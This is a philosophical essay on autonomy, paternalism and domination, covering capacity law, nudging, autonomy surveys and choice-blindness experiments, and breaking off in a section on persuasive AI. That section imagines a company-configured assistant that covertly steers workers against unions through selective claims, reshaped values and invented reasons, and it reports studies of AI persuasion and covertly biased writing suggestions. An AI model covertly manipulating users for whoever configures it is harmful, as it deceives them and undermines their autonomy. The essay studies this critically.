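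Begon adds that choosing the threshold may itself be paternalist. Officials who distrust a group's choices may set the threshold at a level its members tend not to meet, and then sincerely report that those choices are not voluntary. She also cites Richard Arneson's point that some people have a settled liking for impulsive decisions. A threshold that requires careful thought would fail them even when they act in character. Arneson also complains that soft paternalists have to attach "enormous overriding moral importance" to the difference between a choice that is just voluntary enough and one that just misses. Steven Wall has suggested that a person's right to be left alone could grow stronger as her choice becomes more autonomous. That would make the cutoff less abrupt, but, as Begon notes, one must still say when a choice is autonomous enough for strong protection.

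Much of the difficulty comes from using one standard for two decisions. An investigator asking whether the company has improperly shaped its workers' opinions can use a high standard, because a worker's failing it means that the company must answer for its newspaper. An official asking whether he may decide for a worker should use a low one, because a worker who fails it may lose her say. Ruth, who trusted a newspaper that the owner secretly censored, could then fail the investigator's test and pass the official's, so the company would have to answer for the censorship, but nobody could sign the card for her. Someone still has to set both standards, but a mistake about the high one no longer takes away the worker's freedom. It remains unclear whether a low standard protects people who seem plainly unable to decide.

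### Mental capacity in England and Wales

The law of England and Wales sets such a bar in the Mental Capacity Act 2005, under which assessors consider one decision at a time. A person can make the decision if she can understand the relevant information, retain it long enough to decide, use or weigh it, and communicate her choice. If she can't, others may in certain circumstances decide for her about medical treatment, money or where she lives. Under the Act, nobody may treat a person as unable to decide "merely because" the decision is unwise.

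This looks like a procedural test with a low bar. But Freyenhagen and O'Shea, in *Hidden Substance*, doubt that courts apply such tests as neutrally as they describe them. In *Re MB* (1997), the Court of Appeal said that a competent patient may refuse even life-saving treatment for an irrational reason or for no reason. It then found that the patient lacked capacity. She had agreed to a caesarean section but was so afraid of needles that she refused the anaesthetic.

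Freyenhagen and O'Shea treat the case as part of a common pattern, in which judges affirm the right to make irrational choices and then find that the person lacks capacity. The pattern is suspicious, but *Re MB* is weak evidence that judges rely on hidden values. Because the woman wanted the operation, a court could find, without holding any view about childbirth, that panic had kept her from acting on her own decision, much as Frankfurt could say that the unwilling addict lacks the will he wants.

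Freyenhagen makes a similar complaint about *Re T* (1992) in *Autonomy's Substance*. Lord Donaldson said in that case that a capable adult has an "absolute right" to refuse treatment, but the court did not give effect to Miss T's refusal. She had turned down a blood transfusion after spending time alone with her mother, a Jehovah's Witness, and the court thought the mother's influence had helped to undermine the decision. The court's reasoning is close to Dworkin's condition of procedural independence. Much can depend on that condition, because a daughter who refused blood for the same reason after years of her own churchgoing would have had a much better claim to have her refusal respected.

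Freyenhagen also points out that passing the capacity test does not give a person an absolute right to refuse treatment. Under the Mental Health Act 1983, doctors can detain and treat some people against their will even though they are competent to refuse, if they have a sufficiently serious mental disorder and may harm themselves. Begon cites Daniel Groll's proposal that the wishes of incompetent patients should influence their treatment, although they should not settle it. Deciding whether a person has capacity is therefore separate from deciding what others may do to her.

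### Value judgements inside neutral tests

Freyenhagen and O'Shea call a test of autonomy neutral if the only values it relies on are those of the person taking it. They argue that no neutral test deals properly with mental disorders that affect what people value. Their main example is an invented patient, Lucy, based partly on interviews with people who have anorexia. Lucy will soon be at serious risk of organ failure unless she gains weight. She is usually lucid and does not want to die, but she doubts that she is as ill as the doctors say, and she would rather die than gain weight. She sees being thin as part of who she is.

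Lucy passes several procedural tests. Her beliefs and desires are consistent with each other and express a stable identity. If she learned in therapy that her wish to be thin began as a reaction to overbearing parents, she might be indifferent or even grateful, so Christman's later test does not exclude her. The official guidance on the Mental Capacity Act appeals instead to compulsion, suggesting that a person with anorexia may be unable to ignore the compulsion not to eat. Freyenhagen and O'Shea reply that Martin Luther supposedly told the Diet of Worms that he could do no other, and nobody considers him less autonomous for it. They argue that an assessor has to rely on values Lucy need not share to distinguish her compulsion from Luther's conviction.

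A rule that mental disorder is incompatible with autonomy, which some passages in Christman and Dworkin seem to support, would often mean judging patients' autonomy by other people's standards. The standard diagnostic manuals define disorders with words such as "excessive", "undue" and "unreasonable", which seldom refer to the patient's own standards. Psychiatrists once hospitalized people for homosexuality, and Soviet dissidents could be diagnosed with "delusions of reformism". The rule would also take away decisions that many people with a diagnosis make well.

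Defenders of neutrality can accept that Lucy is autonomous or look more closely at her case. Suppose she comes to believe the doctors and still refuses food. She then resembles a hunger striker who would rather die than give in, and whose decision many people would respect. One possible reason to treat her differently is that thinness is not worth dying for, but that is a substantive judgement. Another is that her illness has damaged her ability to think about food, whereas the striker made up his mind before he began to starve. A neutral theorist can use the second reason if patients like Lucy generally change their minds once they recover. But nobody can find out whether Lucy herself would without first feeding her against her will.

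The other example in *Hidden Substance* is Roger, who has schizophrenia and diabetes. He agrees that people with diabetes should take their medicine, but he believes that he is God and that no physical disease can harm him. A neutral test seems able to exclude Roger because his choice depends on a factual mistake. Freyenhagen would answer that reasonable people disagree about evidence as well as values. A woman who refuses a transfusion because God forbids it also relies on a belief that her doctors may think unfounded, and the law lets her refuse. An assessor who accepts her belief and rejects Roger's needs some standard for telling faith from delusion.

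These are real difficulties for doctors, but they matter less to a theorist of domination, who can say what the newspaper did to Ruth without explaining Lucy's case. Freyenhagen's general argument applies more widely. He separates three things that "content-neutral" might mean: that a test rules out no choice, that it rules out no reason for a choice, or that it contains no norms at all. Nobody can write a test of the last kind. Even the demand for consistency is a norm, and a contestable one, since a man who ought to care for his sick mother and also ought to join the resistance may be reasoning perfectly well. "Manipulation" is a normative word too. Procedural tests are therefore not value-free, but they can contain norms about how people should form preferences without ruling out any preference because of its content.

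Freyenhagen thinks liberals should ask whether citizens who are open to argument would accept a test's values after free and extended discussion, rather than whether the test is neutral. He thinks some restrictions on content might then be acceptable. His example is Germany's Basic Law, which voids any agreement that restricts the right to form unions. He takes this to suggest that a worker cannot autonomously sign that right away. But the law can also be explained as protecting workers from economic pressure, which doesn't imply that those who sign have failed a test of autonomy. Freyenhagen grants that real laws often fit either explanation. In the company town, such a law would cancel a no-union clause but leave every worker free to refuse the card.

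His appeal to what citizens would accept also creates a problem for theories of power. He concedes that positions on slavery and the status of women once seemed beyond dispute. If power can shape what people want, it can also shape the values they agree on, so one has to know whether their discussion was free. Lukes left much the same question open when he asked what people would choose under relative autonomy.

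Freyenhagen and O'Shea make more practical proposals. They favour a weakly substantive test, which would still leave room for unwise decisions. They think assessors should say openly which values they rely on, and the public should be able to contest those values, with extra weight given to people who have had the disorders in question and to their carers. Because of psychiatry's history, they also want a very high threshold for treating people without consent, even people who lack capacity. They give up neutrality and try to limit paternalism by changing who sets the test and what can happen to people who fail it.

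### When the helper affects the result

Most discussions assume that whether a person is autonomous is settled before anyone considers interfering. Christman rejects this assumption in his 2013 article, using the case of Irina, a young woman who has escaped forced prostitution in a foreign country. Her aid worker has reason to think she may go back to the brothel, where she would probably face violence and drug addiction. On the standard view, the worker first finds out whether Irina is autonomous, then respects her choice if she is and may override it if she is not.

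But the worker's behaviour can affect the result of the test. According to relational theories of autonomy, people can govern themselves only if others recognise them as able to judge for themselves, or at least if they have some sense of being recognised in this way. After what has happened to her, Irina may have little trust in her own judgement. If the worker is condescending or leaves her alone, she may be unable to weigh her options and so fail the test. The worker would then be free to override her, despite having helped cause the failure.

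Christman's solution is for helpers to value autonomy as well as respect it. Respecting someone's autonomy mainly limits what others may do to her, whereas valuing it gives them a reason to strengthen it. The worker should therefore talk with Irina about what she wants from her life and take her answers seriously. Christman does not think this lets the worker impose her own values. The worker's disapproval of Irina's choice does not by itself justify paternalism.

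This closes the loophole, but it gives the helper a new kind of influence. She takes part in the reflection meant to show what Irina wants, and she also judges when Irina has recovered enough for the answer to count. Christman admits that this will be a matter of judgement. A helper who keeps the conversation going until Irina agrees with her could sincerely believe she is still restoring Irina's autonomy. One safeguard would be to have somebody else decide when the conversation is over.

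The loophole also exists at the mill, where a company that has kept its workers ignorant can cite their ignorance as a reason to manage their lives. Even when a lack of autonomy permits some interference, it is a poor reason to let that company interfere.

### "Better off, as judged by themselves"

In *Nudge* (2008), Thaler and Sunstein wrote that their aim in nudging people was to make them better off, as judged by themselves. Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, says that this standard was never meant as a way of avoiding paternalism. He and Thaler accept a mild paternalism, and the standard restricts what paternalists may do. He compares this kind of paternalism to a GPS device, which is meant to find a better route than the driver would but lets her choose the destination.

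This works well in many cases. Luke has heart disease and wants to take his medicine but forgets, so his doctor sends him text messages, and he is glad of them. Ted wants to stop smoking but can't until the government puts pictures of diseased lungs on the packets. Both men approve of the nudge before and after it works. To show that cases like Ted's are common, Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any problem of self-control, and 70 percent said yes. He calls the survey preliminary, and it does not show that these people would want a government to help them.

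Other people have no clear preference until they are nudged. Mary's employer enrols her in a cheap health plan with limited cover, and she likes it and doesn't want to switch. If it had enrolled her in an expensive plan with generous cover, she would have liked that one too. Thomas can't decide whether to have an operation. He follows his doctor's advice, and he would have followed the opposite advice just as contentedly. Such people judge themselves better off whichever way they are nudged.

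The economist Robert Sugden had already argued, in *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles*, that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two readings of their standard. The first covers only people who recognise that they have a self-control problem, which leaves out much of what Thaler and Sunstein recommend. The second refers to what people would prefer if they were free of error and bias, which covers far more cases, but somebody else has to work out those preferences, so the standard no longer works as a rejection of paternalism. Sugden also doubts that such hidden preferences exist. Hausman (2022) raises a similar difficulty in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*. Calling a choice flawed requires a standard of correctness, and Thaler and Sunstein use the person's own preferences, purified of mistakes. But behavioural economists have found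 that people do not have a stable ranking of their options.

In Mary's and Thomas's cases, Sunstein looks instead at what people think afterwards. Sugden replies, in a passage Collins quotes in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, that by this standard any nudge that changes Thomas's decision makes him better off as judged by himself. Sunstein largely accepts this but says the standard still excludes some nudges. For example, an employer who moved the salads to the front of the cafeteria would violate it if the staff hated salad. However, to choose between two nudges that would both please people, a planner has to consider their welfare directly or find out what informed people pick when they have to choose for themselves. Sunstein also sees the danger of relying on people's later approval, and recalls the end of *1984*, where Winston Smith loves Big Brother.

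Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, extend the point to life-changing experiences. The standard gives no unique answer in these cases, because people might be happy with their choice either way. The father whom the government nudged into adopting, for example, judges the nudge by values he acquired afterwards. Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, tries to replace the standard with his weighted average, so that the later self does not decide alone. Paul and Sunstein think that comparing people's welfare may settle such cases, although it may be impossible to measure the two lives on one scale.

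Asking for approval beforehand would stop planners from relying on satisfaction they produced themselves, but it would exclude some nudges that seem harmless. In Sunstein's example, Jonathan likes to use his phone while driving, and vivid warnings persuade him that it is dangerous. He might well have rejected the warnings in advance. They seem acceptable because they are true and relevant, and his approval before or afterwards matters little. Approval afterwards is an even poorer guide to whether a nudge is acceptable when someone can reliably produce that approval, as a skilled marketer or a persuasive AI system might.

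The same problem would arise if the mill had to choose a default for new workers. Whether it enrolled them in the union unless they opted out or left them out unless they opted in, most would probably keep the default and be content. The mill therefore cannot use their approval to choose between the defaults, and deciding which is better for them requires a view of their real interests. The mill could instead set no default and require each new worker to tick yes or no. That respects her choice as far as a form can, but years of reading the company's newspaper may already have shaped it.

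## Measuring endorsement in surveys and experiments

Philosophers can stipulate that the mill worker endorses her refusal, but an investigator at a real mill would have to ask her. Psychologists already ask people how far their reasons for acting are their own, and development researchers have asked poor households similar questions.

### The Relative Autonomy Index

Self-determination theory, the psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci's theory of motivation, sorts a person's reasons for acting by how far she has accepted them. External reasons are rewards, punishments and other people's orders. Introjected reasons come from a rule that she has taken in but not accepted, and that she obeys to avoid shame or disapproval. A reason is identified if she thinks the activity important, and integrated if that judgement also fits her other values. Intrinsic reasons lie in the activity itself,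 such as enjoying it.

The theory's own forms, *The Self-Regulation Questionnaires* (2022), include one that asks schoolchildren why they do their homework. They rate each suggested answer from 1 (not at all true) to 4 (very true). "Because I'll get in trouble if I don't" is an external reason, feeling bad about oneself is introjected, wanting to understand the subject is identified, and "Because it's fun" is intrinsic. The researcher averages the ratings for each type and combines the averages:

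Relative Autonomy Index = 2 × intrinsic + identified − introjected − 2 × external

The result lies between −9 and +9. A positive score means that reasons the child accepts outweigh the pressures on her.

Vaz, Pratley and Alkire (2016), in *Measuring Women's Autonomy in Chad Using the Relative Autonomy Index*, describe a version for adults that merges identified, integrated and intrinsic reasons into one "autonomous" average:

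Relative Autonomy Index = 3 × autonomous − introjected − 2 × external

EMERGE, a collection of empowerment measures at the University of California, San Diego, includes the wording of the questions. Those about not taking part in groups come closest to the union case. Suppose the loyal mill worker rates her reasons for staying out of the union. She gives a 1 to avoiding trouble and a 1 to doing what others tell her, so her external average is 1. She gives a 1 to keeping others from thinking poorly of her and a 3 to pleasing others, so her introjected average is 2. She gives a 4 to finding the refusal personally important and a 4 to believing it is right whether or not others agree, for an average of 4. Her index is 3 × 4 − 2 − 2 × 1 = 8.

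Other workers who refuse the card might answer like this:

| Worker | External | Introjected | Autonomous | Index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loyal to the company | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Afraid of losing her company house | 4 | 2 | 1 | −7 |
| Hypnotised into refusing | 1 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Loyal, but would also lose her house | 4 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Has hardly thought about it | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The index separates the frightened worker from the loyal one, as Frankfurt's test does. But it gives the last two workers the same score, although the company threatens one and leaves the other alone. In *A review and empirical comparison of motivation scoring methods*, Howard, Gagné and colleagues (2020) note that the index reduces all types of motivation to one number, and that researchers use several other scoring methods, each with its own assumptions. An investigator looking for domination should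 therefore report the external average separately.

The index resembles the hierarchical test more than any other philosophical test. It measures whether a person accepts the reasons she acts on, which was Gerald Dworkin's question in 1970, though it does not measure her desires about her desires. It improves on Frankfurt's test in the case of Friedman's reluctant housewife, who would probably say that she does the dishes to avoid feeling ashamed, an answer that lowers her autonomy score.

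The index leaves out Dworkin's other condition, procedural independence, because every question concerns the reasons a person has now. The hypnotised worker therefore gets the highest possible score. If the company stopped threatening the frightened worker and spent ten years winning her over with its newspaper, her index could rise from −7 to 8. Ryan and Deci call this kind of change internalisation and treat it as a gain in autonomy, but Lukes would want to know who brought it about. Adding a question about the past would not help much, since she cannot report an instruction to the newspaper's editor if she has never heard of that instruction.

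### Women in Chad and in farming households

Surveys of women's power usually ask who makes the decisions in a household. Vaz and colleagues object that the answers do not show whether a woman wants to make those decisions. She might leave the large purchases to her husband because she does not care about them, or because he would be angry if she interfered.

The study used a nationally representative 2012 survey of 6,232 women and 3,365 men aged 15 or over in 4,426 households. The survey asked about activities such as housework, paid work and taking part in groups, and asked people who did not have a job, make large purchases or join groups why not. On average, women scored lower than men, with the largest gaps in housework and employment. The abstract reports a gap in all eight domains, but only women answered the questions about feeding infants, and the detailed results show no such gap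 for household purchases. All the men in the sample headed households, and women who headed households scored higher than other women on housework and employment, so part of the gap may come from position in the household.

More educated men tended to have higher scores, but education made no clear difference to women's scores. Women's scores were not positively related to their happiness either, and for housework and groups the relationship was slightly negative. A theorist of domination needs a measure that does not simply rise with contentment. But the correlations with other indicators were all weak, 0.25 at most, as one would also expect if the answers were very noisy.

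Some answers did not fit the theory. Respondents' ratings did not separate external from introjected reasons, so Vaz and colleagues merged the two and recalculated the index, which hardly changed anyone's rank. In several domains, people who said they acted for a reward or benefit also tended to say they acted from their own values, so the researchers dropped the reward question there. This seems right, because a woman who works to feed her children can regard the wage as her own reason for working. The decision also shows how a questionnaire can build in a view of which motives are really a person's own. "To please others" raises the same problem, since the index counts it as pressure even when somebody values pleasing others.

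Autonomy scores were lower for not doing something than for doing it in every group, including men. Vaz and colleagues suggest that people may never have consciously chosen not to have a job or belong to a group, and they recommend interviews to check whether the two kinds of score are comparable. The same doubt applies to scores for not joining a union, at least among workers whom nobody has ever asked to join.

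The index is also part of the Women's Empowerment in Agriculture Index. *Women's empowerment in agriculture and productivity change* explains that this larger index combines ten indicators, such as belonging to a group, into a score from 0 to 1 and counts a woman as empowered if she scores at least 0.80. According to ANSIRH, a research programme on reproductive health, researchers have used the autonomy questions with a nationally representative sample of the main male and female decision-makers in rural Bangladeshi households. Vaz and colleagues report that in pilot studies in Uganda, Bangladesh and Guatemala, no characteristic of a person or household was strongly associated with empowerment in all three places, so education and wealth are poor substitutes for asking people directly.

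A later version for evaluating projects replaces the ratings with short stories about people who spend their income for different reasons. *The power of the collective empowers women*, a study of self-help groups in India, gives the scoring. Recognising oneself in the story about acting from one's own values adds 3 points, the coercion story subtracts 2, the disapproval story subtracts 1, and the story about having no alternative counts for 0. A woman needs at least 1 point, so she passes if she recognises herself in the story about her own values and in at most one of the coercion and disapproval stories. A woman who says she is coerced but also acts from her own values can therefore pass, which is lenient if the aim is to find coercion.

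### People who defend choices they did not make

All these scores assume that people can report why they act as they do. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, tested this with a card trick. They showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three of the pairs, the experimenter secretly swapped the cards, handed participants the photograph they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it.

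When the face they had chosen was swapped for the one they had rejected, people noticed immediately in only 46 of 354 cases (13 percent). Including swaps they reported later, they detected no more than 26 percent. They were no less likely to notice when the two faces looked similar. Most people gave reasons for the choice they had not made, and independent raters judged these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as those for real choices. Some explanations mentioned features that only the rejected face had. The researchers call this effect choice blindness.

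Choosing between strangers' faces matters little to people, so it would be rash to conclude from such choices that the mill worker doesn't know why she refuses the card. However, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, found something similar with political opinions during a Swedish general election. They secretly altered people's survey answers to match the opposing political camp, and people detected no more than 22 percent of the changes. Some also became more open to voting for the other side.

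That last result did not hold up in Argentina. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, repeated the procedure shortly before the 2015 presidential election. In the live version, 56 people caught 40 percent of the altered answers they had to justify, and none changed their voting intention. In an online version completed by 3,106 people, 5 percent of those with altered answers changed their intention, against 3.9 percent of a control group, a difference that could easily be chance. The online changes were smaller, moving answers only just past the middle of the scale, but the live version reversed them. Argentina was also sharply divided over the outgoing government, and some participants said they had strong feelings against the other party. People may therefore accept a false record of their view on a policy without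 changing their vote.

Rieznik and colleagues also found that people were less confident in altered answers than in genuine ones, even when they did not ask to change the altered answers. Measuring confidence in surveys may therefore detect something that a simple question about endorsement does not.

The Swedish group then tested whether the false answers last. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues asked 140 people on a university campus to mark their agreement with twelve policy statements on a tablet. The tablet moved two of the answers to the opposite side of the scale. Participants then went over four answers with the experimenter, and half of the participants also had to explain each one. Participants accepted about half of the altered answers as their own. They rated the same statements again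 a few minutes later and about a week later, before the experimenters told them about the altered answers.

When people accepted an altered answer, 73 percent of their ratings a few minutes later were on the new side of the scale. A week later the figure was 41 percent, compared with 12 percent for unaltered answers. In a second experiment with 232 people, the figures were 67 percent after a few minutes and 47 percent after a week, compared with 17 percent for unaltered answers after a week.

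These figures overstate the trick's effect on an average opinion, because people who accepted a change had usually been less confident beforehand. Comparing all altered answers with all unaltered ones, whether or not people caught the change, avoids this bias. By this measure, a single false answer on a screen had a modest effect. On a 100-point scale, it moved opinions by about 13 points at first and 5 points after a week in the first experiment, and by 12 and 7 points in the second.

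Strandberg and colleagues also report that, among people who accepted the altered answers, opinions shifted more in those who gave reasons for them. Across all altered answers, the difference was not statistically significant in either experiment, partly because people who had to explain themselves caught slightly more of the changes. *Depolarizing American voters*, by the same group, found that false answers could make people see themselves as more open to the competing candidate, at least momentarily. The researchers think that people infer their reasons from their own answers.

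If so, a person's explanation is weaker evidence of ownership than it seems. Walsh's condition of dialogical reflection requires that a person be able to answer for her choice, and many people in these experiments could answer for choices they had never made. Walsh could reply that they showed a real ability to give reasons, which is all her condition requires. But then a good explanation is evidence of competence and provides little evidence of where the preference came from.

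Stated endorsement still has some value as evidence despite these experiments. People noticed about half of the altered policy answers, mostly those they had been more confident about, and unaltered answers barely changed in a week. A worker who has argued about unions for years is probably harder to fool than a student with a mild opinion on school funding. The results cast the most doubt on her memory of what she used to think. Christman's 1991 conditions depend on that memory, because they ask whether she resisted, or would have resisted, the development of her attitudes at the time. Someone who can't recognise her own answer after a few minutes is a poor source of evidence about her attitudes ten years ago.

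### What a historical measure would need

To apply the historical test, an investigator would therefore need to survey people before the influence begins. At the mill, the investigator would ask new workers what they think of unions, how sure they are and what they value, and would repeat the questions every year or so. The early answers would replace the workers' memories of what they used to think. Nobody could do this for beliefs that people acquire in childhood.

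The investigator also needs a record of the influences on people's views. Strandberg and colleagues knew which answers the tablet had moved, and those answers were chosen at random. In a company town, the equivalent record is the newspaper's archive, the owner's instructions and a list of subscribers. Comparing readers with non-readers is not enough, because subscribers may have liked the company before they opened the newspaper. Offering free subscriptions to a random half of the new workers would give a better estimate of the newspaper's effect on people's views.

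The remaining step is to tell people how their preference arose and ask them again. For Christman's later version, the question should not be only whether Ruth still opposes unions. The investigator should also find out whether she is now alienated from her opinion, which takes more than regret. Asking her several times over some months would come closer to his "variety of conditions". Because her reaction can depend on the wording, different people should get different true descriptions of what the owner did. (Where no such follow-up is possible, signs of regret in people's later messages, for example to an AI system, are a cheaper substitute.)

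The 1991 conditions require asking new workers a different question at the start, namely whether they would go on reading the newspaper if its owner were cutting stories about successful strikes. Asking this warns them, which changes the process under study. The investigator could ask a random half of the new workers and use their answers to estimate what the others would have said. This design is ethically uncomfortable if the investigator already knows about the censorship and lets the other half go on reading unwarned.

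Telling people that someone has manipulated them is itself an influence. It may lead them to drop an opinion they would have formed anyway, or to say what they think the investigator hopes to hear. A comparison group should therefore get an equally long but unremarkable account of how the newspaper works. The investigator should also run the same procedure on union members, using a record of what the organisers told them. Neither precaution helps with someone like Beth, whose new values would lead her to thank the manipulators. The early survey is the only evidence of what changed in her.

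Suppose that 100 workers who refused the card learn about the owner's instructions and 30 of them disown their refusal, while 10 out of 100 do so in the comparison group. Disclosure then accounts for about 20 of the 30, but the experiment cannot identify which 20. Christman's test is about one attitude of one person, whereas the experiment gives a result for a group. The group result may be enough for an investigator who wants to hold the company responsible for its newspaper, but it would not entitle the labour board to tell any one of these women that her refusal was not her own.

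## How persuasive AI can produce endorsement

In the Swedish experiments, a single false answer on a tablet slightly shifted people's political opinions for at least a week. An AI system that someone consults every day has far more opportunities to influence her. People also ask these systems whether their own behavior was good and what they ought to think, so whoever controls such a system can influence both what people want and the reflection that leads them to accept those wants.

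### Three workers with the same assistant

Suppose the mill company gives every worker a free AI assistant on her phone. The workers use it to check payslips, swap shifts, write letters and settle arguments. The company has configured it to favour the company, and the workers don't know this. Grace, Marta and Joan all start at the mill intending to join the union, and each would have deleted the assistant on her first day if she had known how it was configured. All three end up refusing a union card and feeling comfortable with that decision.

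Grace asks the assistant what unions have done for mill workers. Within seconds she gets a long reply about closures, dues and failed strikes, and every follow-up question brings another. Most of the claims are true, but the company's configuration determines which ones appear. She concludes that unions shut mills. She still wants steady work and safe machines, but now thinks a union would make her lose both. The assistant has changed her preference without changing the standards she judges it by.

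Marta never asks the assistant about unions. She asks whether she was wrong to snap at the foreman, whether a colleague who complains is selfish, and whether she may take a day off when the mill is behind with an order. The assistant praises loyalty and treats complaining as a character flaw. After two years Marta judges everyone, including herself, by their loyalty. When the organiser offers her the union card, she refuses it and is proud of refusing. In her case, the assistant changed her preference by changing the standards she judges by.

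Joan refuses to sign a union card because a foreman has hinted that her husband could lose his job. Her refusal bothers her, and she asks the assistant to help her work out why she refused. It generates a sensible paragraph about dues, the small rise in wages she could expect, and a mill that closed in the next valley. Joan has thought about all of these before. She changes a few words, feels relieved, and from then on gives these as her reasons. The assistant has taken part in her reflection and supplied the account of how her preference arose.

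| Worker | What the assistant changed | Frankfurt's test | Christman's 1991 test | Christman's later test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grace | Her opinion of unions | Passes | Fails | Depends on whether the claims hold up |
| Marta | The standards she judges by | Passes | Fails, going by her values when she arrived | Probably passes |
| Joan | Her account of why she refused | Seems to pass | Fails | Fails only if somebody tells her the truth |

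Joan would have failed Frankfurt's test that afternoon, because she was acting on a fear she did not want to act on. Strictly, she still fails it if fear is what really moves her. But she no longer believes that fear moves her, so nobody can find this out by asking her. Her autonomy score on the questionnaire about reasons for acting would rise overnight.

All three fail the 1991 version because they would have resisted the assistant's influence if they had noticed it. Marta's failure is less clear than the others' because her resistance would have faded over time. On her first day she would have deleted the assistant, but by the second winter she might have thanked the company for it. The replies she reads that winter pass the test when judged separately, but the two years as a whole fail it. Christman's conditions do not specify how long a period of influence should count as one process.

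Under the later version of the test, an observer would tell each woman about the configuration and see how she reacts. Grace can check the claims against a full record of the region's strikes, using the standards she already had. If the claims are misleading, she will probably feel tricked and disown her opinion, but if they hold up, she may reasonably keep it. Marta judges what she is told by her new standard and may find that the company was only doing its duty. The assistant's paragraph does not adequately describe how Joan came to refuse, since it leaves out the foreman, but she would probably start from it if she examined herself in private.

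Dworkin's condition of procedural independence excludes Joan's refusal quite easily, since she accepts it only because of a false account of her own motives. In Grace's and Marta's cases, the condition leads to familiar disputes about newspapers and upbringing.

### Arguments in large quantities

Grace's case has the most evidence. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then exchanged messages with an AI system or a human persuader, without knowing which, and rated the proposal again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI system about a neutral topic.

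The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the proposals themselves, did about eight hours of paid research, and earned more the better they did relative to the AI systems. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points more than the neutral chat did, and the AI systems moved them by a further 4.6 points. Forty-three debaters then practised against the AI system and looked at what it would have written in their place, but this did not significantly improve their results.

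The AI systems seem to have won by saying more. Their replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, whereas a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI systems to roughly human length and speed, the systems did no better than the coached debaters. An unrestricted AI conversation contained about 37 checkable claims, compared with about 12 in a restricted one. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in how far opinions moved, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 percent.

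Hackenburg and colleagues suggest several reasons why more claims might persuade people better, but their data are not enough to tell which is right. Each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person, or people may take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. The reason matters for Dworkin's condition. If one of the 37 facts was exactly what Grace needed to know, she changed her mind in a respectable way. If the length of the list convinced her, she probably did not weigh the arguments at all. The transcripts and the change in her rating could be the same in both cases.

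Her own impression would not help much either. People's sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false (a correlation of 0.05). The feeling of having learned a lot was also as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones. Grace may therefore be wrong even if she sincerely reports that she has looked into the matter and now understands unions better.

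In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants again, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the same proposals, most of them about ten months after the conversation. The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This is mildly reassuring for Christman's later test, which asks how a person would react in a variety of conditions, since an opinion that fades within months will not survive many of those conditions. But Grace has the assistant with her every day, and nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase such effects.

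Persuasion also affected how much people donated. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after chatting with an AI system or a professional canvasser. The AI system raised donations by about 15 pence more than the canvassers did. About four and a half months later, the same people received another £1, and the researchers found no effect of either kind of conversation on what they gave.

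These experiments measured opinions and donations, but not whether people who had changed their minds regarded the new opinion as their own or would have minded learning how the persuader worked. People probably accept an opinion they have just reached by considering arguments, so the AI systems likely produced endorsement along with agreement, but this is an inference.

### Suggestions while a person writes

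An assistant can also change people's views without arguing with them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. One group wrote unaided. The others saw suggested continuations from GPT-3, an early large language model, and hidden instructions made the suggestions favour one side.

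Compared with people who wrote unaided, those whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely to argue for it, and those whose assistant was critical were about twice as likely to argue against it. On average, participants wrote 63 percent of their sentences without accepting a suggestion, so they were not simply letting the software do their work. In a survey after the writing task, 45 percent of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who wrote unaided. The shift was small in both directions, about a fifth of a standard deviation.

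Only 10 percent of participants noticed that the suggestions were unbalanced when the suggestions supported their own view, compared with 30 percent when the suggestions contradicted it. Most participants did not think the assistant had affected their argument.

In the experiment, the researchers did not ask for people's opinions before the writing task, in case this committed them to a position. They asked afterwards what people had thought beforehand. Those recollections shifted with the assistant people used, by 14 percent of a standard deviation, which makes them a poor baseline for the experiment. This is another reason not to rely on memory when applying Christman's 1991 conditions.

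Jakesch and colleagues think that people with no firm opinion may infer one from what they find themselves writing, much as people in the choice-blindness experiments defended choices they had not made. A later experiment suggests that this cannot be the whole explanation. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports on research led by Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University, whose second experiment had 1,097 participants. According to Williams-Ceci, attitudes shifted even among people who accepted none of the suggestions. These people cannot have inferred their opinion from words they never adopted, so reading and considering the suggestions may be enough. *Reactive Writers* (2026) notes that researchers still lack a detailed understanding of how biased suggestions bring new ideas into people's writing.

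Suppose Grace writes to her sister about the card and the assistant keeps offering to finish her sentences. She reads each suggestion, accepting some and rejecting others. In one sense she has paid attention to how her opinion was developing and has not resisted, as Christman's 1991 conditions require. But she could only see the suggestions one at a time, and she would have resisted the pattern if she had seen it. The conditions give the right result only if "paying attention" includes knowing what the company has hidden from her.

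### Asking a chatbot who is right

Marta's case involves a slow change in a person's standards. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to studying this. It uses the term "situational disempowerment" for the extent to which a person has inaccurate beliefs about reality, makes value judgements that are not authentic to her values, or acts in ways that do not fit her values.

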